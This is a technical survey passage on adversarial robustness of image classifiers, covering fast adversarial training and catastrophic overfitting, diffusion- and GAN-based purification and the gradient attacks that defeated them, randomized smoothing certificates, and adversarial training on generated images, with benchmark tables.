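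It also explains the two zeros in the table of starting points. From a zero start, FGSM changes each pixel by exactly −ε or ε, or not at all if the gradient is zero. A step of 2ε from a random start also ends at −ε or ε after clipping. In both cases the network rarely trains on perturbations between those two values, which is where Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tend to lie.

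Pan asked why training does not repair the damage. He compared the collapsed weights with a still-robust running average of the weights from before and during the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimising the loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. This fits well with the bending explanation, since the loss comes from a one-step attack that no longer works.

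Other explanations focus on what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a planted trigger. On this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes the trigger. These accounts are compatible and may describe the same event at different levels.

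### Remedies and their cost

One family of remedies keeps the loss surface straight. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), proposed GradAlign, which penalises differences in direction between the gradient at an image and at a random point η nearby:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)$$

This prevents collapse even at larger perturbation limits, but it is slow because the trainer has to differentiate the gradients themselves. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aligned logits instead of gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then found they could drop the alignment and just add noise to the images before the FGSM step.

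N-FGSM similarly uses noise that extends beyond ε and leaves out the clipping. Random noise is therefore useful in adversarial training as an addition to the gradient step rather than a replacement for it.

#### Comparing methods under the same conditions

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than 20 methods under the same conditions, with no extra training data. (Adding millions of generated images can raise robustness further, but at a much higher cost.) This selection shows AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs:

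| Training | Main idea | CIFAR-10 | Minutes on CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Zero start | 37.28% | 33 | 14.87% |
| Free | Shared backward pass | 44.34% | 33 | 13.51% |
| Fast | Random start | 43.09% | 32 | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | Wider noise, no clipping | 47.77% | 32 | 18.79% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | Smoother convergence | 48.64% | 30 | 18.74% |
| GradAlign | Aligned gradients | 47.99% | 94 | 17.87% |
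| ELLE | Locally linear loss | 32.46% | 49 | 18.81% |
| LIET | Removal of label information | 49.99% | 43 | 19.88% |
| NuAT | Penalty on logit differences | 50.10% | 49 | 10.20% |
| PGD | Multi-step attack | 44.33% | 116 | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | Multi-step attack | 50.49% | 117 | 19.77% |

N-FGSM and FGSM-RS-CS improve on fast training while taking practically no longer. LIET takes about 37% longer and NuAT 54% longer. GradAlign takes three times as long on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet it took 10 hours, longer than PGD's 7.9.

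Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which version of PGD is the baseline. The single-step methods use weight averaging, so the fairer comparison is with PGD that also uses it, shown in the last row. The best single-step methods in the benchmark are slightly worse than this version on CIFAR-10 and about equal on Tiny ImageNet, and they train in well under half the time.

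Some methods were also unreliable, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation of CIFAR-10 accuracy between runs was 25 points for ELLE and 5 for fast training. Pan and Yao kept the weights with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which reduces the effect of a later collapse in training. That is probably why plain FGSM scores 37.28% instead of nearly zero.

#### The latest methods

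SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues proposed in June 2026, adjusts the attack's step size to the curvature of the loss. If the loss is a quadratic that curves downwards, it peaks at a step of $\alpha/(1-v)$. SORA estimates $v$ from earlier batches, replaces $\alpha$ in this formula with a constant and caps the result at $2\varepsilon$. It then gives every pixel a random step between zero and that value. The estimate adds little computation because training already computes almost everything it needs. A related measure, the cosine between $g$ and $g'$, began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

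The benefit is largest on unusual data. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, SORA had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM had 1.90%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA had 18.56% and N-FGSM had 15.52%. Teymourian and colleagues used the settings that earlier papers recommended for the rival methods, which might have disadvantaged those methods on new data. But they also searched for better settings and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and datasets such as CIFAR-10, so a method that seems robust on CIFAR-10 may not be robust on other datasets.

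In November 2026, Pan proposed resetting the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. The reset needs no extra passes through the network. Pan combined it with a single-step method that penalises differences between clean and perturbed logits. Without the reset, this method collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. With it, none collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, the combined method reached 27.15%, compared with 26.90% for PGD training, with about half the computation.

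Pan calculates that four successful runs are consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%, so they do not prove that the method is safe. The reset also fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses its robustness too. One run of the underlying method collapsed without any drop in validation accuracy.

### Passes per update

The number of forward-backward passes predicts training time well when everything else is equal. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues measured 13.1 seconds per epoch for free training, 25.4 for fast training and 104.9 for 7-step PGD, a ratio of about 1 to 1.9 to 8.

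By this measure, training on noise saves at most one pass per update compared with fast training. ZK-GanDef did not save even that, since its epochs took slightly longer than those of FGSM training. The table counts forward-backward passes for one weight update on a batch of perturbed images:

| Training | Passes for the perturbation | Passes for the weights | Total per update |
|---|---|---|---|
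| Random noise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Free | Shared with the weights | 1 | 1 (each batch gets $m$ updates) |
| Single-step (FGSM, fast, SIM-Adv) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| K-step PGD | K | 1 | K + 1 |
| 7-step PGD | 7 | 1 | 8 |

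## 2018–2026: Removing or averaging out perturbations at test time

Other defences train without adversarial examples and instead do extra computation for each image at test time. *Adversarial purification* cleans the image with a generative model before classifying it. *Randomized smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. Neither approach trains for a particular kind of attack.

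### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a GAN on clean images. To classify an input $x$, the defence searches for the random numbers $z$ from which the generator $G$ makes the closest image:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The classifier then labels $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. If the generator can produce only natural-looking digits, the one closest to $x$ should not contain the perturbation. The search uses gradient descent on $z$, typically 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, and keeps the best match.

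A single search often ends at a poor match, so accuracy depends heavily on the number of starting points. With 100 steps, clean accuracy on MNIST was 70% with one starting point and 99.7% with 20. Longer searches kept improving clean accuracy, but accuracy on transferred FGSM examples peaked at about 93% with 400 steps and fell to 91% with 1,600, because the generator starts to reproduce the perturbation too when given enough steps.

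Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracies between 92% and 99% for four MNIST classifiers under white-box attacks, including CW and FGSM at ε = 0.3. They compared their method with adversarial training on FGSM examples, a weak baseline.

Samangouei and colleagues' own results also contain a warning sign of gradient masking, because transferred examples did more damage than white-box ones. On MNIST, one classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM but 91.4% under FGSM examples made on a substitute network. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy was 87.9% under the white-box attack and 47.9% under the transferred one. They had counted it as a strength that a white-box attacker must differentiate through every step of the search.

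### How attackers defeated it

An attacker can skip that calculation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the fact that a purifier $g$ returns an image close to its input. Their method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the purifier normally in the forward pass but treats it as leaving the image unchanged in the backward pass:

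$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The approximate gradient is good enough for an attack with many steps. PixelDefend purifies images with a model that generates them pixel by pixel. BPDA cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% originally claimed.

BPDA worked less well on Defense-GAN, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST, but Athalye and colleagues showed that the idea behind the defence was unsound. For every digit they tried, they found a similar image among the generator's own outputs that fooled the classifier. The necessary changes were only 1.46 times as large as those that fooled the undefended classifier. If Defense-GAN's search for theNearest generator output were perfect, it would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong. The attack failed against the full defence only because that search was inaccurate and usually returned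 a slightly different image.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, later revised the attack to allow for that inaccuracy. They looked for a generated image that stays misclassified when random noise moves it a little:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ M\!\left(G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

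Here $M$ is the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit, τ is random noise, and 784 is the number of pixels. The attack averages over 100 noise samples at each step. It left Defense-GAN with 3% accuracy in the configuration that Athalye and colleagues had attacked, and 5% with the original settings. The limit corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 4.0, which is a large change for MNIST but less than half the length of a perturbation that moves every pixel by 0.3.

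#### Training on pairs of generated images

Jalal and colleagues then used a generative model to strengthen adversarial training. Their "overpowered" attack looks for two similar generated images that the classifier treats differently:

$$\max_{z,z'} \; L\big(C(G(z)),\, C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + \epsilon$$

where $C$ is the classifier and η is the largest distance from a real image to the generator's nearest output. If a real image and its perturbed copy both lie within η of generated images, and within ε of each other, those generated images can be at most $2\eta+\epsilon$ apart. Searching over pairs therefore covers every such attack on real images, as well as images that are not in the training set.

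Jalal and colleagues started from a PGD-trained MNIST network, made one small update on 50 of these pairs, ran five more epochs of PGD training, and repeated this about ten times. Under 40-step PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, the resulting network's accuracy was 96.26%, compared with 89.93% for PGD training alone. With a limit of 2.5, accuracy fell to 95.21% for their network and 76.09% for the PGD-trained one, although both were trained with a limit of 1.5. Such a small drop for their network could mean unusually good robustness or a masked gradient, and they report only PGD attacks on the finished network. The method also depends on a generator that covers the data well, which was much easier to build for digits than for photographs.

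### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models produce better and more varied images than the GANs of 2018, and they already know how to remove noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built a defence on this called DiffPure. It first mixes the possibly attacked image $x_a$ with Gaussian noise η:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\eta$$

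As $t^*$ rises from 0 to 1, α falls and noise replaces more of the image. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together. More noise therefore reduces the effect of the perturbation, but it also obscures the rest of the image. With too much noise, purification may turn an image of a cat into one of a dog. They used $t^* = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet.

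DiffPure outperformed adversarial training in its original evaluation. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra real data, had 87.50% and 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 had 40.93% robust accuracy with DiffPure and 37.89% with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues attacked only 512 images because each attack took so much computation, so sampling error alone is about two percentage points.

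DiffPure's advantage over adversarial training was larger on other kinds of attack. An adversarially trained network kept 49.0% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, but only 19.2% at an ℓ2 limit of 1 and 4.8% when the attacker shifted pixels slightly instead of changing their values. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three attacks.

In an ablation, Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps. Clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness makes the defence stronger. But randomness also makes the attack's gradient noisier, so removing it may simply have made the attack work better.

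### Re-tests with better gradients

A proper attack on DiffPure has to differentiate through the whole denoising process. Doing this directly takes too much memory because it requires storing the intermediate results of every step. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. This keeps memory use constant, but numerical errors make the gradient inexact.

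Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients through a version of the process with fewer, larger steps. They also recommended PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random runs of the defence before each attack step. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to the same problems of memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

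*ADBM* (2024) also avoids the shortened process. Its attack recomputes intermediate results as needed to save memory, so it can use the full gradient, and it takes many EOT samples and PGD steps. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83% with 100 denoising steps and 41.02% with ten. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise treats the original 70.64% as an overestimate.

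*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) collects results for several defences on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, all with the same wide residual network as the classifier. Of the three networks it lists, the adversarially trained one is the most robust.

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD (with EOT for purifiers) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 63.38% | 66.01% | 63.38% |
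| DiffPure | 90.07% | 63.06% | 46.84% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim, eight purification runs | 90.16% | 70.47% | 55.82% | 55.82% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 71.09% | 59.52% | 59.52% |

AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against the adversarially trained network, as expected, but 11 to 16 points weaker against the purifiers. The last column therefore gives the fairest comparison, and adversarial training leads there. BPDA was weaker still against DiffPure, leaving it with 81.45% accuracy, although the same technique had removed nearly all of PixelDefend's robustness.

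Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, purification looks better. Against the more damaging of the two attacks, DiffPure kept 79.45% accuracy, NADD 81.03% and Lee and Kim's method 83.59%, compared with 78.80% for the best adversarially trained network of that size. However, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by six or seven points more than PGD did. If a future attack did the same to the purifiers, most of their lead would disappear.

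#### More noise and fewer steps

NADD is designed to use much more noise without losing the content of the image. During denoising, it pulls the image towards the original input plus a random vector whose length lies between a minimum and a maximum. The maximum keeps the result recognisable, and the minimum, part of what Nguyen and colleagues call the "ring proximity condition", should stop the model from copying the perturbation back in.

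The pull has to stop before the last denoising steps. When Nguyen and colleagues kept it on until the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the model reconstructed the attacked image. They also added fresh noise during denoising, which improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks but reduced clean accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues describe NADD's 44.23% on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 as a record for both purification and adversarial training. That result comes from AutoAttack, which overstated NADD's robustness on CIFAR-10 by more than 11 points, and they give no PGD result for ImageNet. NADD leads Lee and Kim's method by 2.07 points, which is about the sampling error for the 512 images tested. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison are also several years old. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed around NADD's correction step to future work, so even the 59.52% on CIFAR-10 may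 be too high.

ADBM instead trains the diffusion model itself to turn noisy adversarial examples back into the clean originals. This trains the purifier on the kind of input it must repair, but it requires adversarial examples for training, which DiffPure was meant to avoid.

#### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

A diffusion model can also replace the classifier. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method adds noise to the image, removes the noise once for each possible class, and picks the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. Computation grows with the number of classes, so a full test on ImageNet's 1,000 classes is impractical.

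Huang and colleagues also tested whether a diffusion model's internal features are robust enough on their own. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen features and fixed the noise so that randomness could not interfere with the attack. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it was not competitive with adversarially trained networks.

### Randomized smoothing

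Randomized smoothing is a certified defence, meaning that its guarantee holds against any attack within an ℓ2 limit. The standard version, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The guarantee comes from this vote, though training on noise helps the classifier label the copies correctly.

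Suppose that the classifier gives the winning label to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. No perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote. This is the formula that Ford and colleagues gave for linear classifiers, with $\Phi^{-1}$ again the inverse cumulative normal distribution. For any other classifier, it gives a distance that is certainly safe.

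The reason is that a flat boundary is the worst case. Moving the image by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the regions that could contain a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses copies fastest is the region on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The share left in that region is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

It stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. A curved boundary can only do better.

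For example, if σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and 99% of copies get the winning label, the certified radius is $0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$.

Nobody can check every possible noisy copy, so the method estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound, which makes the guarantee statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if every copy agrees, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

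#### Why it says little about 8/255

The radius is an ℓ2 length, while most of the defences so far aim to resist small changes to every pixel. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

This is three times the radius in the example. A radius of 0.58 guarantees protection only against changes of up to about 2.7/255 per pixel.

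Certifying a radius of 1.74 is very demanding at any noise level:

| Noise (σ) | Share of copies that must get the winning label |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | All but about two in a trillion |
| 0.5 | 99.97% |
| 1.0 | 95.9% |

With the weakest noise, the classifier would have to be almost perfect, and no sample of practical size could confirm that it was. The strongest noise has a standard deviation equal to the full range of a pixel and hides most of the image. The guarantee also covers many perturbations that an ℓ∞ defence doesn't need to handle, such as drastic changes to a few pixels. An image that can't be certified at a radius of 1.74 may therefore still resist attacks at 8/255.

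The mismatch grows with image size. On ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 4/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

#### Diffusion models as denoisers

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman and colleagues (2020) therefore placed a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, which let them certify it without retraining. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. It removes the noise from each copy of the image in a single step, the classifier labels each denoised copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

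For ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 49% in Cohen and colleagues' work to 71% with the diffusion model. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation within that radius, so a stronger attack cannot lower it. Spread evenly over every pixel, a perturbation of this size changes each value by only about 0.33/255. The 71% therefore cannot be compared with NADD's 44.23%, which is for perturbations of up to 4/255.

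Like DiffPure, this method uses a diffusion model on noisy images. Its guarantee relies on counting votes rather than on a failed attack, so the dispute over gradients does not apply to it.

#### Guarantees from a single pass

Some networks provide a guarantee without sampling. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build networks whose logits, taken together, cannot change by more than $K$ times the length of any change to the input. The gap between two logits can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}K$ times that length, so the certified radius is

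$$R = \frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

With $K = 1$ and a gap of 1 between the top two logits, the radius is about 0.71. Calculating it takes one forward pass and involves no sampling error.

However, keeping $K$ small restricts what the network can learn. Lai and colleagues designed layers that preserve the length of their input exactly, which keeps $K$ within the limit without making the signal fade from layer to layer. They report better certified accuracy than earlier networks of this kind, again for ℓ2 perturbations. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences generally either need much more computation per prediction or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained models.

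### Cost per prediction

An adversarially trained classifier is no slower to use than an ordinary one. The other defences repeat their extra work for every image:

| Defence | Work for each image | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 1 classifier pass | – |
| Defense-GAN | 2,000 generator steps (200 from each of 10 starts) | About 0.68 s |
| DiffPure | 100 denoising steps | 4.13 s |
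| Lee and Kim, eight runs | 620 denoising steps | 46.98 s |
| NADD | 29 denoising steps | 1.08 s |
| Randomized smoothing with a certificate | 100,000 classifier passes | – |
| Lai and colleagues | 1 classifier pass | – |

The Defense-GAN time is for small greyscale images on a GTX TITAN X, a consumer graphics card from 2015. The three diffusion times are for ImageNet images on an H100, a much faster data-centre processor. Randomized smoothing needs far fewer copies if the user wants a label without a certificate. With a diffusion denoiser, each copy must also pass through the denoiser.

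Nguyen and colleagues describe NADD as 47 times faster than the previous best method, which uses eight purification runs. It is about four times faster than DiffPure. They suggest using it in autonomous vehicles, but a camera produces many images per second, and NADD takes more than a second per image.

Purification requires no adversarial training, so it could still save computation for a classifier that makes few predictions. In 7-step PGD training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the attacks add 35 million forward-backward passes. If each takes about as much computation as three forward passes, that equals 105 million forward passes. DiffPure uses 100 passes through its diffusion network per image. If that network were the same size as the classifier, DiffPure would use up the savings after about a million predictions, and NADD after about 3.6 million. The savings would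 run out much sooner if the alternative were free or fast adversarial training.

Slow predictions also make a defence harder to test. For each CIFAR-10 image, Nguyen and colleagues' PGD attack takes 200 steps and averages 20 random runs at every step, so it purifies the image 4,000 times and computes a gradient each time. This is why Nguyen's and Nie's teams both measured robust accuracy on only 512 images.

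## 2021–2026: Adversarial training on generated data

Since 2021, the most robust classifiers have used generative models only during training, to supply extra labelled images, whereas purification runs a generative model on every image the classifier receives. The extra images make adversarial training more effective but don't reduce the computation it requires, because PGD on the target model still produces the perturbations.

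Rob-GAN already trained on attacked GAN images in 2018, but its generator and classifier learned together. The later methods train the generator first, usually on the classifier's own training set, and save a large collection of its images. Adversarial training then runs on a mixture:

$$\min_\theta \; r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(\hat{x},\hat{y})\big]$$

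Here $r$ is the weight on real images. The label $\hat{y}$ is either the class that the generator was set to produce or the one that an ordinary classifier assigns. For $\ell_{\text{rob}}$, most groups use a loss called TRADES:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y) = L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, weighted by β (often 5), measures how far an attack can move the predicted probabilities $f(x)$.

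### Robust overfitting

More images help because standard adversarial training overfits badly. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a WideResNet-28-10, a wide residual network with 36 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.57% at its best, after 86 epochs, but only 44.89% by the end. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, and in a similar run it finished nearly 60 percentage points above robust accuracy on the test images.

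This problem is called *robust overfitting*. Much of the protection the network learns applies only to its 50,000 training images. The attack used in training still works, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. Developers usually keep the weights from the best epoch, so longer training brings no benefit.

Training on extra photographs makes networks much more robust. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time was 57.14% without additional data and 65.87% with photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. The creators of that collection have withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.

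Cropping, recolouring or blending existing images had not closed the gap. Gowal and colleagues argue that the altered images stay too close to the originals. To test this with mixup, which blends pairs of images, they searched for each blended image's nearest neighbour in the feature space of a separate network. For 90% of the blends, the nearest neighbour was a training image.

### Which generators help

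Gowal and colleagues compared four generative models trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. They drew a million images from each, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and trained a WideResNet-28-10 with 10-step PGD. They also tried a deliberately crude generator, which fits a Gaussian to the pixels of each class and produces coloured blurs.

They took 10,000 images from each generator and checked whether each image's nearest neighbour was a training image, a test image or another generated image. With a perfect generator, each of the three would be the nearest neighbour a third of the time. Lower FID scores are better.

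| Generator | Type | FID | Nearest neighbour is another generated image | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | Blurs | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | Variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | Diffusion model | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

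DDPM, an early diffusion model, helped most even though StyleGAN2 had the better FID. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) similarly found that, of three generators, only DDPM prevented robust overfitting.

It is surprising that blurs help at all. The gain of 0.93 points is a little over twice the standard deviation between training runs, and every mixture with between 50% and 90% real images improved robustness. Gowal and colleagues explain it with three conditions:

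1. The classifier that labels the generated images is right about every realistic image.
2. The generator never produces adversarial examples for that classifier.
3. Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

They proved that under these conditions, a network of unlimited capacity can become as robust as one trained on the true distribution. The proof allows the generator to produce some unrealistic images, because an unlimited network can fit them without doing worse on realistic ones. A real network has limited capacity, so it benefits more from images that resemble the test data.

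The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The DDPM images still raised robust accuracy to 58.15% when the classifier that labelled them was only 74.47% accurate.

#### A measure that predicts the benefit

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, gave a bound on how well robustness carries over from generated to real images. Let $\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)$ be the average distance from an image in distribution $D$ to the nearest point that classifier $h$ gets wrong. If $\tilde{D}$ is the generator's distribution, with the same share of each class, then

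$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{D}) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big| \;\le\; W(D,\tilde{D})$$

where $W$ is the lowest average distance between real and generated images when each real image has a generated partner of the same class. The proof is short. If two images of one class are a distance $d$ apart, their distances to the nearest error can differ by at most $d$. Averaging over the best pairing gives the bound.

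$W$ is hard to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues use a discriminator. An ordinary one is no help, because even a four-layer network could tell real images from those of every generator almost perfectly. They therefore let an attacker perturb the images before the discriminator receives them. If $R(\epsilon)$ is the best accuracy a discriminator can achieve when the attacker may change each image by up to ε, their measure is

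$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \Big(R(\epsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\, d\epsilon$$

When the two distributions are close, a small perturbation makes their images indistinguishable, $R$ quickly drops to one half, and ARC is small. To test the measure, they trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on a million images from one generator at a time and no real images:

| Training images | FID | ARC | AutoAttack accuracy |
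|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 real images) | – | – | 48.7% |
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, while FID puts several far from their true positions. DDPM is the only diffusion model in the table, so the result is stronger evidence about GANs than about how to choose between diffusion models. ARC also takes a lot of computation because it requires adversarially training a separate discriminator for each perturbation limit.

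Training on the DDPM images alone gave better robustness than training on the real images. Using both raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 53.1% to 60.6%. StyleGAN images lowered it to 52.5%, whereas Gowal and colleagues had gained almost four points from StyleGAN2. They tuned the share of real images separately for each generator, which may explain part of the difference.

### Better diffusion models and longer training

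Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, on 100 million DDPM images. This was higher than every RobustBench entry that used extra photographs.

Two years later, Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. They kept the same classifier design, batch size and number of epochs, but used half as many generated images. Robust accuracy rose to 70.69%, and clean accuracy rose from 88.74% to 93.25%. EDM can generate images of a chosen class, so they need no separate labelling.

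Their experiments with the smaller WideResNet-28-10 show how many images it takes to stop robust overfitting in a 400-epoch run:

| Generated images | Best AutoAttack accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With 500,000 images, the decline disappears. An epoch is still 50,000 images, real and generated combined, so a 400-epoch run uses at most about 16 million generated images. It could not have used most of the last 49 million, which may be why they seem to add little.

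With overfitting gone, longer training helps again. With 20 million generated images, final accuracy rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. Most of that improvement came in the first 1,600 epochs.

#### Whether image quality explains the gain

Wang and colleagues conclude that a lower FID leads to better robustness. They varied the number of denoising steps in EDM and trained on a million images each time. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54 and 57.78% robust accuracy, ten gave 2.48 and 62.81%, and 20 gave 1.82 and 63.35%. With 40 steps, FID and robustness were both slightly worse than with 20.

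FID therefore works well for comparing settings of one model. It is less reliable across models, as the StyleGAN2 results showed, and even across two versions of EDM. With 20 steps, the version that ignores class labels had a better FID (1.96) than the class-based version with ten (2.48), but gave lower robust accuracy (62.45% against 62.81%). Accurate labels probably matter here as well as realistic images.

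Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, found a more extreme mismatch between FID and robustness when they repainted generated images in the style of random paintings. The repainting made FID much worse, but classifiers trained on the images became more robust to ordinary image corruptions. This may not hold for adversarial examples.

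### Scaling laws and a possible ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. With $N$ parameters, $D$ training images and a generator whose FID is $F$, their fit is

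$$\text{loss} = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

A larger network shrinks the first term, more images shrink the second, and only a better generator shrinks the third. The formula also predicted the losses for two sets of generated images not used to fit it.

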